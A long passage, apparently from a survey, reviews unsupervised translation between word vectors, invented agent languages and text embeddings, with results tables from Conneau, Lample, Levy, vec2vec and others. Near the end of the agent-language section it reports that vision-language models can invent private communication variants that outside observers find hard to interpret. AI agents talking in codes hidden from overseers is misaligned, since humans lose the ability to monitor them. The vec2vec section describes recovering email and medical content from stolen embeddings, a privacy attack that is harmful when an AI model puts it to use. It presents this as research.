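For example, suppose each word's vector has only two numbers. English "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" is at (0.8, 0.6), while Italian "gatto" is at (0, 1) and "cane" is at (−0.6, 0.8). The formula gives a quarter turn, which moves both English words exactly onto their translations. The same turn then translates every other English word.

After mapping, a word can be translated as its nearest neighbour in the other language. But in spaces with many dimensions, some vectors are hubs, close to a great many others, so too many words get the same translation. Conneau and colleagues correct for this with a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which doubles the similarity between two words and subtracts each word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a hub has similarity 0.75 to the mapped word and an average of 0.7, while a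 less central word has similarity 0.70 and an average of 0.5. Leaving out the mapped word's own average, which is the same in both scores, the hub scores 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 and the other word 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the less central word is chosen as the translation.

The test used 1,500 words per language pair. The table gives the percentage for which the program's first choice among 200,000 candidates was a correct translation:

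| From English to | Adversarial matching | After refinement | With a 5,000-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.7 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| French | 77.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| German | 70.1 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Russian | 37.2 | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| Chinese | 23.4 | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Esperanto | 18.6 | 28.2 | 29.3 |

For Spanish, French and German, the program did slightly better without a human dictionary than with one. Conneau and colleagues suggest that this is partly because refinement can find more than 5,000 pairs to align. For Russian and Chinese, a dictionary still helped considerably.

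Wikipedia suited the method because its language editions cover many of the same subjects in a similar style. In a separate test from English to Italian, the method was right 66.2% of the time with vectors from Wikipedia and 45.1% with vectors from general web pages. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the gain from switching vectors to the different text.

### From words to sentences

A dictionary alone gives clumsy translations. Lample and colleagues used one as the starting point for a system that translates whole sentences. One network, the encoder, turns a sentence in either language into a series of vectors, and another, the decoder, turns the vectors into a sentence in whichever language the user chooses. Both languages share these networks, apart from their word vectors. Training combines three tasks:

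1. **Denoising.** The program takes a real sentence, drops each word with probability 0.1 and shuffles the rest slightly, so that no word moves more than about three places. The networks learn to restore the original sentence. Without this damage, they would only learn to copy.
2. **Back-translation.** The current system translates a real French sentence into English, probably badly. The program damages the result in the same way, and the networks learn to recover the French original from it. They do the same in the other direction.
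3. **Adversarial matching.** A discriminator learns to tell from the encoder's vectors which language a sentence came from, while the encoder learns to prevent this.

Back-translation works because the translation mistakes are only in the input, and the networks always learn to produce sentences that people wrote. As the system improves, the translations it learns from improve too. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) independently combined denoising and back-translation in a similar way.

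One French caption in the test describes "une femme aux cheveux roses", a woman with pink hair. The word-for-word dictionary gave "a woman at hair roses". After one round of training, the system wrote "a woman at glasses", and after two, "a woman at pink hair". The third round corrected "at" to "with".

Lample and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. On image captions translated from English to French, word-for-word translation scored 8.5, while the system scored 27.5 after one round and 32.8 after three. The same networks scored 56.8 when trained on paired sentences. On news, word-for-word translation scored 6.3, the system 15.1, and the networks trained on paired sentences 28.0. The system translated news about as well as one trained on 100,000 sentence pairs.

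The starting dictionary matters a great deal. On captions, a system without pre-aligned word vectors scored 25.3 after one round, because back-translation still began with the word-for-word dictionary. A system with aligned vectors but no back-translation scored 25.4, and one with neither scored 8.8.

Without paired sentences, it is also hard to know when to stop training. Lample and colleagues translated sentences into the other language and back, then measured how closely the result matched the original. During a training run, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with actual translation quality. Across different settings the correlation was 0.75, and the settings chosen this way were sometimes one or two BLEU points worse than those chosen with 500 sentence pairs.

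As with the weather station, a good round trip can't rule out a consistent swap of "rain" and "snow". Lample and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with adversarial matching, since two languages can occupy the same region of vector space without their sentences matching up. In their system, the dictionary and the need to produce normal sentences make such swaps less likely. If "umbrella" appears near "rain" and "skis" near "snow" in the English text, and the equivalent French words follow the same pattern, such a swap produces odd sentences.

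### When the geometry differs

These methods assume that the vectors of two languages have similar geometry, so that a single rotation can align them. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested when this holds. They used the program of Conneau and colleagues and compared it with a simple alternative, which takes words with identical spelling in both languages as a dictionary and runs only the refinement stage:

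| Language pair | Correct without a dictionary (%) | Correct with identical words (%) | Difference in geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
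| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

The program failed completely for Greek, Estonian and Finnish. Using a much larger Finnish collection, with 1.7 billion words, didn't help. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that word endings are part of the reason. Finnish and Estonian have more than ten grammatical cases, so a single English noun corresponds to many forms, each with its own vector. The program could still align Estonian with Finnish, which has a similar structure.

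Differences in subject matter caused equally severe failures. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish vectors on parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. The program worked when both sets of vectors were trained on the same kind of text, but its accuracy was close to zero when they were trained on different kinds.

Accuracy depended even on the algorithm used to train the vectors. Two common algorithms are skip-gram, which predicts a word's neighbours from the word, and CBOW, which predicts the word from its neighbours. Accuracy was 81.9% when the English and Spanish vectors both came from skip-gram, but 0.0% when the Spanish vectors came from CBOW instead. The CBOW vectors weren't bad, since the similarities between them agreed well with human judgments. This matters for translating a neural network's code, because that code and any set of English vectors will almost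 certainly come from different training procedures.

The last column of the table measures the difference in geometry. Søgaard and colleagues draw a graph for each language, with words as points and lines connecting nearest neighbours. They then compute the matrix L = D − A, where A shows which points are connected and D shows how many connections each point has. The eigenvalues of L summarise the graph's shape and don't depend on how the points are labelled. The score is the sum of squared differences between the largest eigenvalues of the two graphs, using enough of them to cover 90% of the eigenvalue total in at least one graph.

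For example, three points in a chain have eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and three points in a triangle have 3, 3 and 0. In both cases the two largest make up at least 90% of the total, so the score is (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4. Comparing two triangles gives 0, however their points are labeled.

Across the eight language pairs, larger differences on this score went with lower accuracy for the program. The correlation was strong, at about 0.89 in magnitude, but eight pairs is a small sample. The calculation also used words with known translations, so it can't be done this way for a code without a dictionary.

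Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, offer a measure that doesn't need known translations. It estimates the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which is the distance between the worst-placed point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud after the best possible alignment. Its correlation with unsupervised accuracy had a magnitude of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for the eigenvalue score on the same languages. But these measures are better at separating easy language pairs from hard ones than at predicting smaller differences. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, compared many sets of vectors for the same language pair and found that more similar geometry often went with slightly worse translations.

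### Ambiguity or a failed search

The program can fail because the two sets of vectors fit several translations equally well, or because they fit one best but the program doesn't find it. Many of the failures above were of the second kind. When Søgaard and colleagues changed only the random starting point, about one run in ten for Greek, Estonian and Finnish did as well as Turkish, so the vectors held enough information even though most runs failed.

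Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, studied VecMap, a program that makes a first dictionary by comparing each word's list of similarities to other words, and then improves it step by step. VecMap usually failed between English and Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese or Thai because its first dictionary was too poor to improve. When Li and colleagues gave it a correct starting dictionary of 74 to 154 word pairs, depending on the languages, it reached accuracies of 18% to 58%.

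They then removed the need for word pairs. The program first compresses the vectors from 300 numbers to 50, aligns the compressed vectors, and uses the result as the starting dictionary for longer vectors. It also removes the direction in which the vectors vary most. In Japanese, that direction accounted for 97% of the variation, so the vectors for nearly all words pointed the same way and looked alike. With both changes, accuracy was between 14% and 56% in all eight translation directions tested.

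*IsoVec* corrects mismatched geometry earlier, while one language's vectors are still being trained. It trains them both to predict neighbouring words and to make the list of similarities between the 2,000 most frequent words resemble the corresponding English list. The program sorts both lists by size before comparing them, so it doesn't need to know which words correspond. In one test, the English vectors came from web pages and the Bengali and Ukrainian ones from news, and the two sides used different training software. Accuracy rose from 0% to about 13% for both languages, slightly better than ordinary training had achieved with matching text and software. However, this requires retraining one side, which isn't possible for someone who wants to understand an existing model's activations.

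Other errors come closer to real ambiguity. Patra and colleagues found that alignment without a dictionary often matches the right groups of words but confuses the words within a group. It translated the English word "aunt" as the Russian word for "grandmother", and likewise "Uruguay" as "Argentina", "comedian" as "actor" and "regiments" as "cavalry".

They reproduced the problem with artificial data, in which two large clusters contained smaller ones. The program always aligned the large clusters, but in half the runs it found a rotation that put the small ones in the wrong places. This barely changes the overall shape of the cloud, so the discriminator provides little signal for correcting it. A few known pairs inside each cluster solve the problem, and such pairs are usually easy to get for human languages. In a network's code, such errors would be hard to notice, because a translation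 with "Argentina" in place of "Uruguay" still fits the subject.

### Complete translation systems

Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, tested how these problems affect a full system. They used one of the best designs of the time, which aligns vectors for words and short phrases with VecMap, builds a phrase-by-phrase translator from them, and uses its output to start back-translation with a neural network. For most tests, the training text came from United Nations documents, which exist in several languages. This allowed them to make the two sides gradually less similar. The table gives BLEU scores on news articles:

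| Training text | French to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| UN documents with sentence pairs | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| The same documents without the pairing | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents in each language | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in one language, English web pages | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Removing the pairing lowered scores by only two or three points. Using different documents from the same source lowered them only a little further for French and somewhat more for Russian. But when the English text came from the web, the system failed. Web text itself was usable, since a system trained on web pages in both French and English scored 22.4.

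The results also varied widely between runs. A second run of the failed French test scored 17.4. Of ten dictionaries made under those conditions, five were almost entirely wrong and five were right at least 15% of the time. Repeating only the alignment on the same vectors changed little, so the difference came from training the vectors. The system scored 0.4 for Nepali and 0.2 for Sinhala, which differ from English in script and structure and have less good-quality text. Languages like these most need translation without paired text.

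By then, other researchers had begun to train a single network on text in many languages before teaching it to translate. Marchisio and colleagues credit this approach with the first good results for Nepali and Sinhala, though some versions also used translated text in other languages. In 2026, general-purpose language models do much of the world's machine translation. They also learn from many languages at once, but their training text includes bilingual web pages, which developers who want good translations have no reason to remove, so the models' success doesn't show how far unpaired text alone can go. The older techniques are still used where paired examples don't exist, as in vec2vec, a 2025 method for translating between the embeddings of different text models.

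### Learning through shared pictures

Pictures can supply some of the grounding that unpaired text lacks. In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to talk about photographs, one in English and the other in Japanese. The English agent describes a photograph, and the Japanese agent must use the description to choose the right photograph out of two. Then they swap roles. Each agent learns its own language from human captions, but no photograph has captions in both languages.

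Each agent has a network that turns pictures into vectors, another that describes those vectors in its own language, and a third that turns foreign sentences into vectors. To win the game, the Japanese agent must turn an English sentence into a vector close to that of the picture the sentence describes. It can then translate the sentence by describing the sentence's vector in Japanese, as if the vector came from a picture.

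With about 110,000 training photographs, the best versions scored 35.3 BLEU from English to Japanese and 24.6 from Japanese to English, compared with 38.6 and 28.4 for a simple translation system trained on paired captions. The gap was much larger with 29,000 training photographs and a test against professional translations. From English to German, the best version scored 6.5, while the system trained on paired captions scored 17.2.

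Lee and colleagues also gave each agent two separate picture networks, one for describing pictures and one for understanding the other agent. The agents played the game just as well as before, but their translations became much worse, so good communication between two agents is not enough to produce a translation. The game requires foreign sentences and pictures to match within the network used for understanding, but the vectors in that network need not mean the same as those in the network used for describing. An agent can therefore pick the right picture for a foreign sentence but be unable to translate the sentence into its own language.

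The pictures can also be misleading. In an experiment with single words, Lee and colleagues used image search results in several languages. Most pictures for the English word "fox" showed a person, while those for German "Fuchs" showed the animal. Although both agents had learned correctly from their pictures, the German agent placed "fox" near "celebrity" and "girl", and the English agent placed "Fuchs" near the German words for kangaroo and lion.

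Sentences about things pictures don't show are even harder to translate. The system translated a German news sentence about people swimming in the Dead Sea all year round as "a man is surfing in the ocean". Most words in the news sentences had never appeared in its training captions, so it had little information to translate from, but its output was still a fluent caption.

*Utilizing Language-Image Pretraining for Efficient and Robust Bilingual Word Alignment* combines pictures with the geometry of word vectors.

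That 2022 paper starts from a large set of images and, for each language, a CLIP model, which is a network trained to match pictures with text. These supply a good starting dictionary of word pairs, which programs such as VecMap often fail to find for distant languages. A version of the Procrustes method then uses the pairs to align ordinary word vectors.

Lee and colleagues also tested their system on Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, as an example of a language with no human translations to learn from. The system learned to translate English captions into Klingon from about 15,000 captions in each language. Because no Klingon captions existed, the researchers made them by running English captions through Bing Translator. The Klingon text therefore described the same things that English speakers notice in photographs. A code that agents invent for themselves might not describe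 those things.

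## Invented agent languages translated into English captions

Unlike the Klingon captions, the codes Levy and colleagues translated were invented by the agents that used them. The team trained pairs of agents on four versions of a guessing game with photographs, then trained a translation system on the recorded messages and on English captions that were not paired with them.

### The game and the translator

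One agent, the Sender, sees a photograph and sends a message. The other, the Receiver, uses the message to pick that photograph out of ten. A message consists of six symbols from a set of 64, followed by an end marker. There are 64⁶, or about 69 billion, possible messages.

The photographs come from MSCOCO, which labels the objects in them with 80 categories, such as "giraffe", and groups these into 12 supercategories, such as "animal". The four games differ in how the program chooses the nine wrong photographs, called distractors:

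- In the random game, they can be any photographs.
- In the inter-category game, they come from nine different categories, none of which is the target's.
- In the supercategory game, they share the target's supercategory, so a giraffe may appear with cows.
- In the category game, they share the target's category, so the Receiver must tell one giraffe photograph from another.

Levy and colleagues expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate.

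Their translator is a system that Chronopoulou, Stojanovski and Fraser (2020), in *Reusing a Pretrained Language Model on Languages with Limited Corpora*, designed for languages with little available text. Training has three stages:

1. A language model learns English by predicting hidden words in a large collection of text.
2. The program adds the new language's symbols to the model's vocabulary and continues training on both languages, here the agents' messages and the captions.
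3. The resulting model provides the starting point for an encoder and a decoder, which learn to translate through denoising and back-translation.

The second stage has to include English. When Chronopoulou and colleagues trained on Macedonian alone at this stage, the model lost much of what it had learned, and the final BLEU score for translation into English fell from 22.0 to 2.7. Translation from German also improved with more text, from 10.7 BLEU with 50,000 German sentences to 24.3 with a million.

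### The scores and what they mean

The table shows how well the agents played and how well the system translated their messages. The last row is for agents that had not learned the game.

| Game | Correct choices out of ten photographs (%) | Message entropy (bits) | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | 78.4 | 7.7 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Category | 70.5 | 6.8 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Random | 80.2 | 7.8 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
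| Supercategory | 77.4 | 9.3 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6 | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Even a perfect translation would score far below BLEU's maximum of 100, so a score of 9 is not as bad as it looks. BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a human caption. One message was translated as "A man on a court with a tennis racket", while the human caption has "woman" instead of "man". The two share 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 pairs, 5 of 7 triples and 4 of 6 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.75, which gives a BLEU score of 75. But a correct caption in different words may share no four-word sequence with the human one, and then it scores close to zero.

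Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, measured how much people's captions of the same photograph differ. A human caption scored 21.7 against five others. This is only roughly comparable with 9.21, because Levy and colleagues scored each translation against five captions separately and kept the best result. Still, it suggests that about 20 is a more sensible ceiling than 100.

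The CLIP score doesn't depend on wording in the same way. It measures how close a sentence's embedding is to the photograph's embedding in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. Real captions score 0.29, and translations of the untrained agents' messages score 0.151. The inter-category translations score 0.191, which is 29% of the way from the untrained score to the real-caption score. These translations are therefore related to the photographs, but much less closely than human captions are. The differences between the four games are smaller than the reported errors of about 0.02, so the CLIP scores can't confirm which game's language is easiest to translate.

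Levy and colleagues also ran the system on about 30,000 Chinese captions, and it scored 5.65. They take this as support for applying the system to agents' languages, which scored slightly higher. But the Chinese test also shows how much the system can lose even when the source text is clear. It translated a Chinese sentence about two zebras strolling across grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field," which is fluent and roughly on theme but names the wrong animal. If a translated agent message contained the same mistake, readers couldn't tell from the English whether the agents had failed to specify the animal or the translator had lost it. The comparison was also uneven, because there were far fewer Chinese captions than agent messages.

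### What the translations recover

The paper's sample translations mostly have the right setting and main objects:

| Game | Human caption | Translated message |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A man in a black shirt is holding a cell phone. | A person in a blue shirt is holding a cell phone. |
| Random | A white table with a laptop and another monitor. | A table with a laptop and a mouse. |
| Category | Two people standing in front of a truck. | Two people are standing in front of a bus. |
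| Supercategory | A group of people walk on a beach. | A group of people and a dog on a beach. |
| Inter-category | A dog laying on a bed with a stuffed animal. | A child sitting on a bed with a stuffed animal. |
| Inter-category | A yellow fire hydrant that is spraying water. | A yellow fire hydrant is on a sidewalk. |

The errors concern colours, actions, secondary objects and sometimes the main subject. The samples are unusually good, because Levy and colleagues chose them from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores. Some good matches would occur by chance. If 4% of photographs showed tennis and 4% of translations mentioned it, about 8 in every 5,000 translations would correctly mention tennis even if the two were unrelated.

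Levy and colleagues noticed that translations often begin with features of the photograph and end with unrelated ones, such as the mouse. They suspect that the system learned to produce sentences of a typical caption length and adds unrelated features to reach it. Chen and colleagues had told the caption writers to use at least eight words, so few of the captions the system learned from were short.

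### How much comes from the captions

The message entropy shown in the table limits how much of each translation can come from the message. Entropy measures how unpredictable a message is, and so how much information it can carry. The 7.7 bits in the inter-category game correspond to about 210 equally common messages, a tiny fraction of the 69 billion possible messages. Picking one photograph out of ten only takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the agents had little reason to use more.

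An English caption contains much more information. In the 2014 paper *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, a language model without access to the photograph predicted each word of a caption with as much uncertainty as a choice among 24 equally likely words. This gives an estimated 4.6 bits per word, or about 48 bits for an average caption of 10.5 words. Some of those bits only concern wording, such as the choice between "racket" and "racquet". But if the message supplies at most 8 of the 48, the rest must come from what the translator learned about captions in general. The message may well indicate a person with a phone, but it probably can't also specify the colour of the shirt, which the translator adds because captions often mention colours.

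The messages do carry information about the subject of the photograph. In a separate test without the translator, Levy and colleagues took photographs labelled with a single concept and guessed the concept from each message, always choosing the one that most often went with it. The guesses had an F1 score of 0.643 across 12 categories, where 1 is perfect. For 67% of messages, more than half of the photographs the message described belonged to one supercategory. For the remaining third, a fixed translation could name the right supercategory at most half the time.

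It is harder to show that the translator finds this information. The score of 0.07 for untrained agents is a poor baseline, because a fluent caption of the wrong photograph would do better. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* reports a BLEU score of 1.7 for real captions moved to other photographs, and 1.2 for sentences from a language model that ignored the photograph, so the translator apparently failed to produce normal captions at all from the untrained agents' messages. The score for mismatched captions may also be higher than 1.7 in Levy and colleagues' test, since they kept the best of five scores. They could have measured it by shuffling their translations among the photographs and scoring them again, but they don't report doing so. Part of the 9.21 may therefore reflect only that the system writes sentences that sound like captions.

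There is also a theoretical reason for wanting this control. In ordinary text, a word appears in many different sentences, and a translator can use the words around it. Each of the agents' messages appears on its own, and almost none of the messages in the test were new. The translator can use how common each message is and which messages share symbols, but not much else. It could easily swap two subjects that are equally common and have similar messages, like rain and snow in the weather station example.

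Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, found that agents' languages share some structure with human ones. They trained a language model first on two million symbols of agents' messages, then on a human language. The first step reduced the model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next word) by an average of 24.6% across ten languages. But training first on strings of balanced brackets, which have no meaning, also helped. Similar statistics can therefore make a language easier to learn without showing what its symbols refer to.

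### Captions of the same photographs

The English captions described the same photographs that the agents had seen. Lample and colleagues avoided this overlap in their caption experiment by taking the English captions from half of the photographs and the French captions from the other half. *Unsupervised Multi-modal Neural Machine Translation* (2018) did the same, so that the system never received both captions of a pair.

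Levy and colleagues didn't test splitting the photographs or replacing the captions with news articles. Judging by the earlier tests with United Nations documents, splitting the photographs might do little harm, but replacing the captions would probably hurt the results.

Some test captions may also have been in the training collection. The paper lists 40,504 test photographs, the size of MSCOCO's original validation set. A later release moved most of that set into the training set. If Levy and colleagues tested on the original validation set, the translator's training data already included many of the sentences used to grade it, though not the corresponding messages.

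### How the game affects translation

The inter-category game produced the language with the highest BLEU score. Levy and colleagues suggest that naming the category is a good strategy when every distractor comes from a different category, and English captions also name categories. This is plausible, but the same strategy should work nearly as well in the random game, where most distractors also come from other categories. Agents in that game had similar accuracy and message entropy, yet their language scored more than two points lower. The reason is hard to determine with only three translated languages per game.

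Harder games did not produce more translatable languages, although Levy and colleagues had expected them to. Messages in the supercategory game were the most varied and the hardest to translate. In the category game, agents used fewer symbols and more predictable messages. The team suspects that these messages refer to low-level image properties, such as angle or background.

Translation from English into the agents' language scored highest for the category game, with a BLEU score of 39.3 compared with 14.6 for the supercategory game. Levy and colleagues see the high score as a sign that this language aligns strongly with English, but repetition within the messages could also explain it. The message for two men playing a video game was s44 s53 s53 s53 s53 s53, and the one for a herd of sheep was s55 s53 s53 s53 s53 s53. A translator that confused the two messages would still get a BLEU score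 of 76.

Languages whose messages corresponded closely to the labelled concepts tended to translate better. Those in which each symbol stood for a single attribute tended to translate worse, although such a code would seem easier to decipher. Yao and colleagues, who trained their translator on messages paired with captions, also found that neat structure was a poor predictor of how useful a language was. The degree to which similar photographs got similar messages had almost no correlation (0.003) with how much a language helped a model learn Hebrew, while the quality of the language's translations into English had a correlation of 0.83 with that benefit.

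### No common language between pairs of agents

Levy and colleagues also compared translations of languages that came from the same game and differed only in the random starting point of training. A test photograph's translation score in one language had almost no correlation with its score in another.

The paper concludes that each pair of agents develops its own language. If the languages were the same code with different symbols, the same photographs should be easy or difficult in all of them, but they aren't. However, an unstable translator could also produce this variation. Training the translator twice on a single language would show how much of the variation comes from the translator, but the paper doesn't include this test.

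*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) tested the idea more directly by pairing agents from 25 separate training runs. Agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with their original partners and 14.4% with partners from other runs. The researchers also trained a decoder to identify the sector a message referred to. It was right 53.5% of the time on the language it learned, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On other languages it was right 27.1% of the time, and 41.6% after the researchers aligned the symbols as well as they could, so the languages differed in more than their choice of symbols.

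A translator trained on one pair of agents therefore can't be expected to work on another pair, even if the agents have the same design and play the same game. The training method can be reused, but each translator took Levy and colleagues about 48 hours to train, twice as long as the agents took.

Two agents can play well together without agreeing on what their signals mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which the sender never sees the receiver's action and both learn only whether they succeeded. All groups learned to coordinate perfectly, but in some, the sender would have responded to its own signal with a different action from the receiver's. These agents then failed with new partners. The problem disappeared in groups of at least three agents that all played with each other. Levy and colleagues' agents had more in common,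 including the network that processed the photographs, but they too learned in isolated pairs.

### Later work

No published replication of Levy and colleagues' experiment appears to exist. As a further check, they propose translating a message into English and back to see whether the Receiver still understands it. This would show whether the English keeps the information the Receiver needs, but not whether the words are right. Having a person choose among the ten photographs using only the English would test both.

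Most later work on interpreting agents' languages is less ambitious than translating messages into full sentences. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, look for the smallest meaningful units with an algorithm that repeatedly finds the piece of a message and the piece of meaning with the strongest statistical link, records the pair and removes it from the data. The algorithm requires the meaning of every message in advance, so it analyses how a language works rather than deciphering an unknown one. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) extracts rules from the messages of two agents in a similar guessing game.

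Agents that already know a human language can invent private languages. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models that process images and text to create new language variants for guessing games. Some variants were more efficient than ordinary language. Models with similar designs and training could independently develop variants that outside observers found hard to interpret.

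## Text and image vectors matched by their geometry

Levy and colleagues' agents sent strings of symbols, which a translator can count. Embeddings of whole texts and images are lists of numbers that almost never repeat, so a translator can use little besides which vectors lie close together. But some embedding spaces already have tools that turn a vector into words. One is an inverter, a program that reconstructs a text from its embedding, usually with the help of the model that produced the embedding. A simpler tool uses that model to embed a list of phrases, such as names of diseases, and picks the phrases closest to the vector.

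These readers also work for an unknown space if a map moves each of its vectors to where the known model would have put the same text. The reader's output then describes the original text, even though nobody has worked out what any number in the original vector stands for.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a program that builds such maps. The paper considers an attacker who has a stolen database of vectors but neither the documents nor the model that embedded them. The attacker knows only the general kind of document, such as English text, and can run a different embedding model on any text of that kind.

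### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Two embedding models give the same sentence completely different numbers, partly because training starts from random values. The hope that their vectors are still arranged alike is based on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their training objective and whether they process text or images.

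*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes what Huh and colleagues mean by such a model. The dot product of two events' vectors should equal their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If rain occurs in 10% of scenes and umbrellas in 2%, they would occur together in 0.2% of scenes by chance. If they actually occur together in 1%, that is 5 times the chance rate, and their PMI is ln 5 ≈ 1.6. A model trained on photographs and one trained on text could both learn this number, because both kinds of data come from the same world.

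Philosophical critics find the hypothesis unclear. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that embeddings align but argues that Huh and colleagues never specify what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation, and that similarity alone doesn't establish what a vector represents.

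Translation without pairs requires the two sets of vectors to have a similar arrangement that is irregular enough to fit in only one way, and a program must be able to find that fit. Jha and colleagues therefore propose the stronger hypothesis that networks with the same objective and type of data, but different training sets and architectures, converge so closely that a program can learn to translate between them without any pairs. Their hypothesis is also narrower, because it doesn't cover translation between images and text.

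### How vec2vec works

Call the two embedding models 1 and 2. For each model, vec2vec has an input adapter, A₁ or A₂, and an output adapter, B₁ or B₂. These are small networks that connect the model's space to a shared intermediate space, the latent space. A further network, T, sits between the adapters and serves both models. To translate a vector x from space 1 to space 2, the program computes

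F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

Using B₁ at the end instead returns the vector to its own space. Training combines four requirements:

- As in the adversarial alignment of word vectors, discriminators should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, or to tell which model a latent vector came from.
- A vector that passes through the latent space and back to its own space should come out unchanged.
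- A vector translated into the other space and back should also come out unchanged. This is cycle consistency, the vector equivalent of back-translation.
- The similarities between pairs of translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

As with the weather station, the two round trips can't detect a consistent swap, such as football for cooking and cooking for football. Only the discriminators and the similarity requirement can, and only if the two subjects occupy differently shaped regions or have different neighbours.

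Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per model, with no passage shared between the two models. The passages came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then tested the translator on vectors of new passages. A translation counted as correct if its nearest neighbour among 8,192 candidates was the other model's vector for the same passage. The table gives the percentage of correct translations for some of the model pairs, and its second column gives the percentage when the vectors were left untranslated.

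| From and to | Natural Questions, untranslated | Natural Questions | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GTE to E5 | 100 | 99 | 91 | 54 |
| Granite to GTR | 0 | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| GTE to GTR | 0 | 91 | 95 | 12 |
| GTR to E5 | 0 | 84 | 53 | 1 |

GTE, Stella and E5 all build on the same older model, BERT, and their vectors are compatible without any translation, so the other pairs are the real test of vec2vec. On Natural Questions, between 82% and 100% of vec2vec's translations were correct for these pairs. Standard matching algorithms did little better than chance, even though Jha and colleagues gave them the set of candidates in advance.

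Translation worked well on tweets for most pairs, but less well on medical records, where accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% among pairs with different base models. Average cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, barely reflects this drop. From GTR to E5, the similarity between the translation and the correct vector was 0.82 on medical records and 0.83 on Natural Questions. But on the medical records, an average of more than a thousand wrong candidates were closer to the translation than the correct vector was. A map can therefore put a vector in roughly the right region without preserving what distinguishes one patient from another.

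The readers' output was similarly mixed. For each translated record, Jha and colleagues took the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted the result as correct if at least one applied. Translating from Granite to GTE gave a correct result for 36% of records, compared with 13% without translation and 100% with GTE's own embeddings. Translating from GTR to E5 made no difference. They also ran an inverter on 50 translated emails from the energy company Enron. For the best model pairs, the language model GPT-4o judged that up to 80% of the outputs revealed something about the email. A note that an expense report was ready for approval came out as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". This reveals the email's subject, which may be all an attacker needs, but doesn't convey what the email said.

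### Unstable runs and a linear alternative

Adversarial training often fails, so Jha and colleagues trained from several starting points and kept the best result. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues argue that results should be averaged over runs, because without pairs one can't tell which run is best. They reran vec2vec on Natural Questions and measured FOSCTTM, the share of candidates that rank above the true match. A perfect translator scores 0 and a random one 0.5. Vec2vec averaged 0.41 over ten pairs of models, so a typical run was not much better than chance.

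This also makes it harder to judge which parts of vec2vec matter. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the similarity requirement, cycle consistency or the latent discriminators, accuracy from GTE to GTR fell from 91% to 0%, and they concluded that each component is critical. They may be right, but the complete method also fails often, so a failure after removing one part is weaker evidence than it would be if the method were stable.

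*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the networks with a single linear map that is close to a rotation. The program first groups the vectors in each space into clusters of similar texts and computes the similarity between every two cluster centres in the same space. It then searches for the pairing of centres across the two spaces that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.

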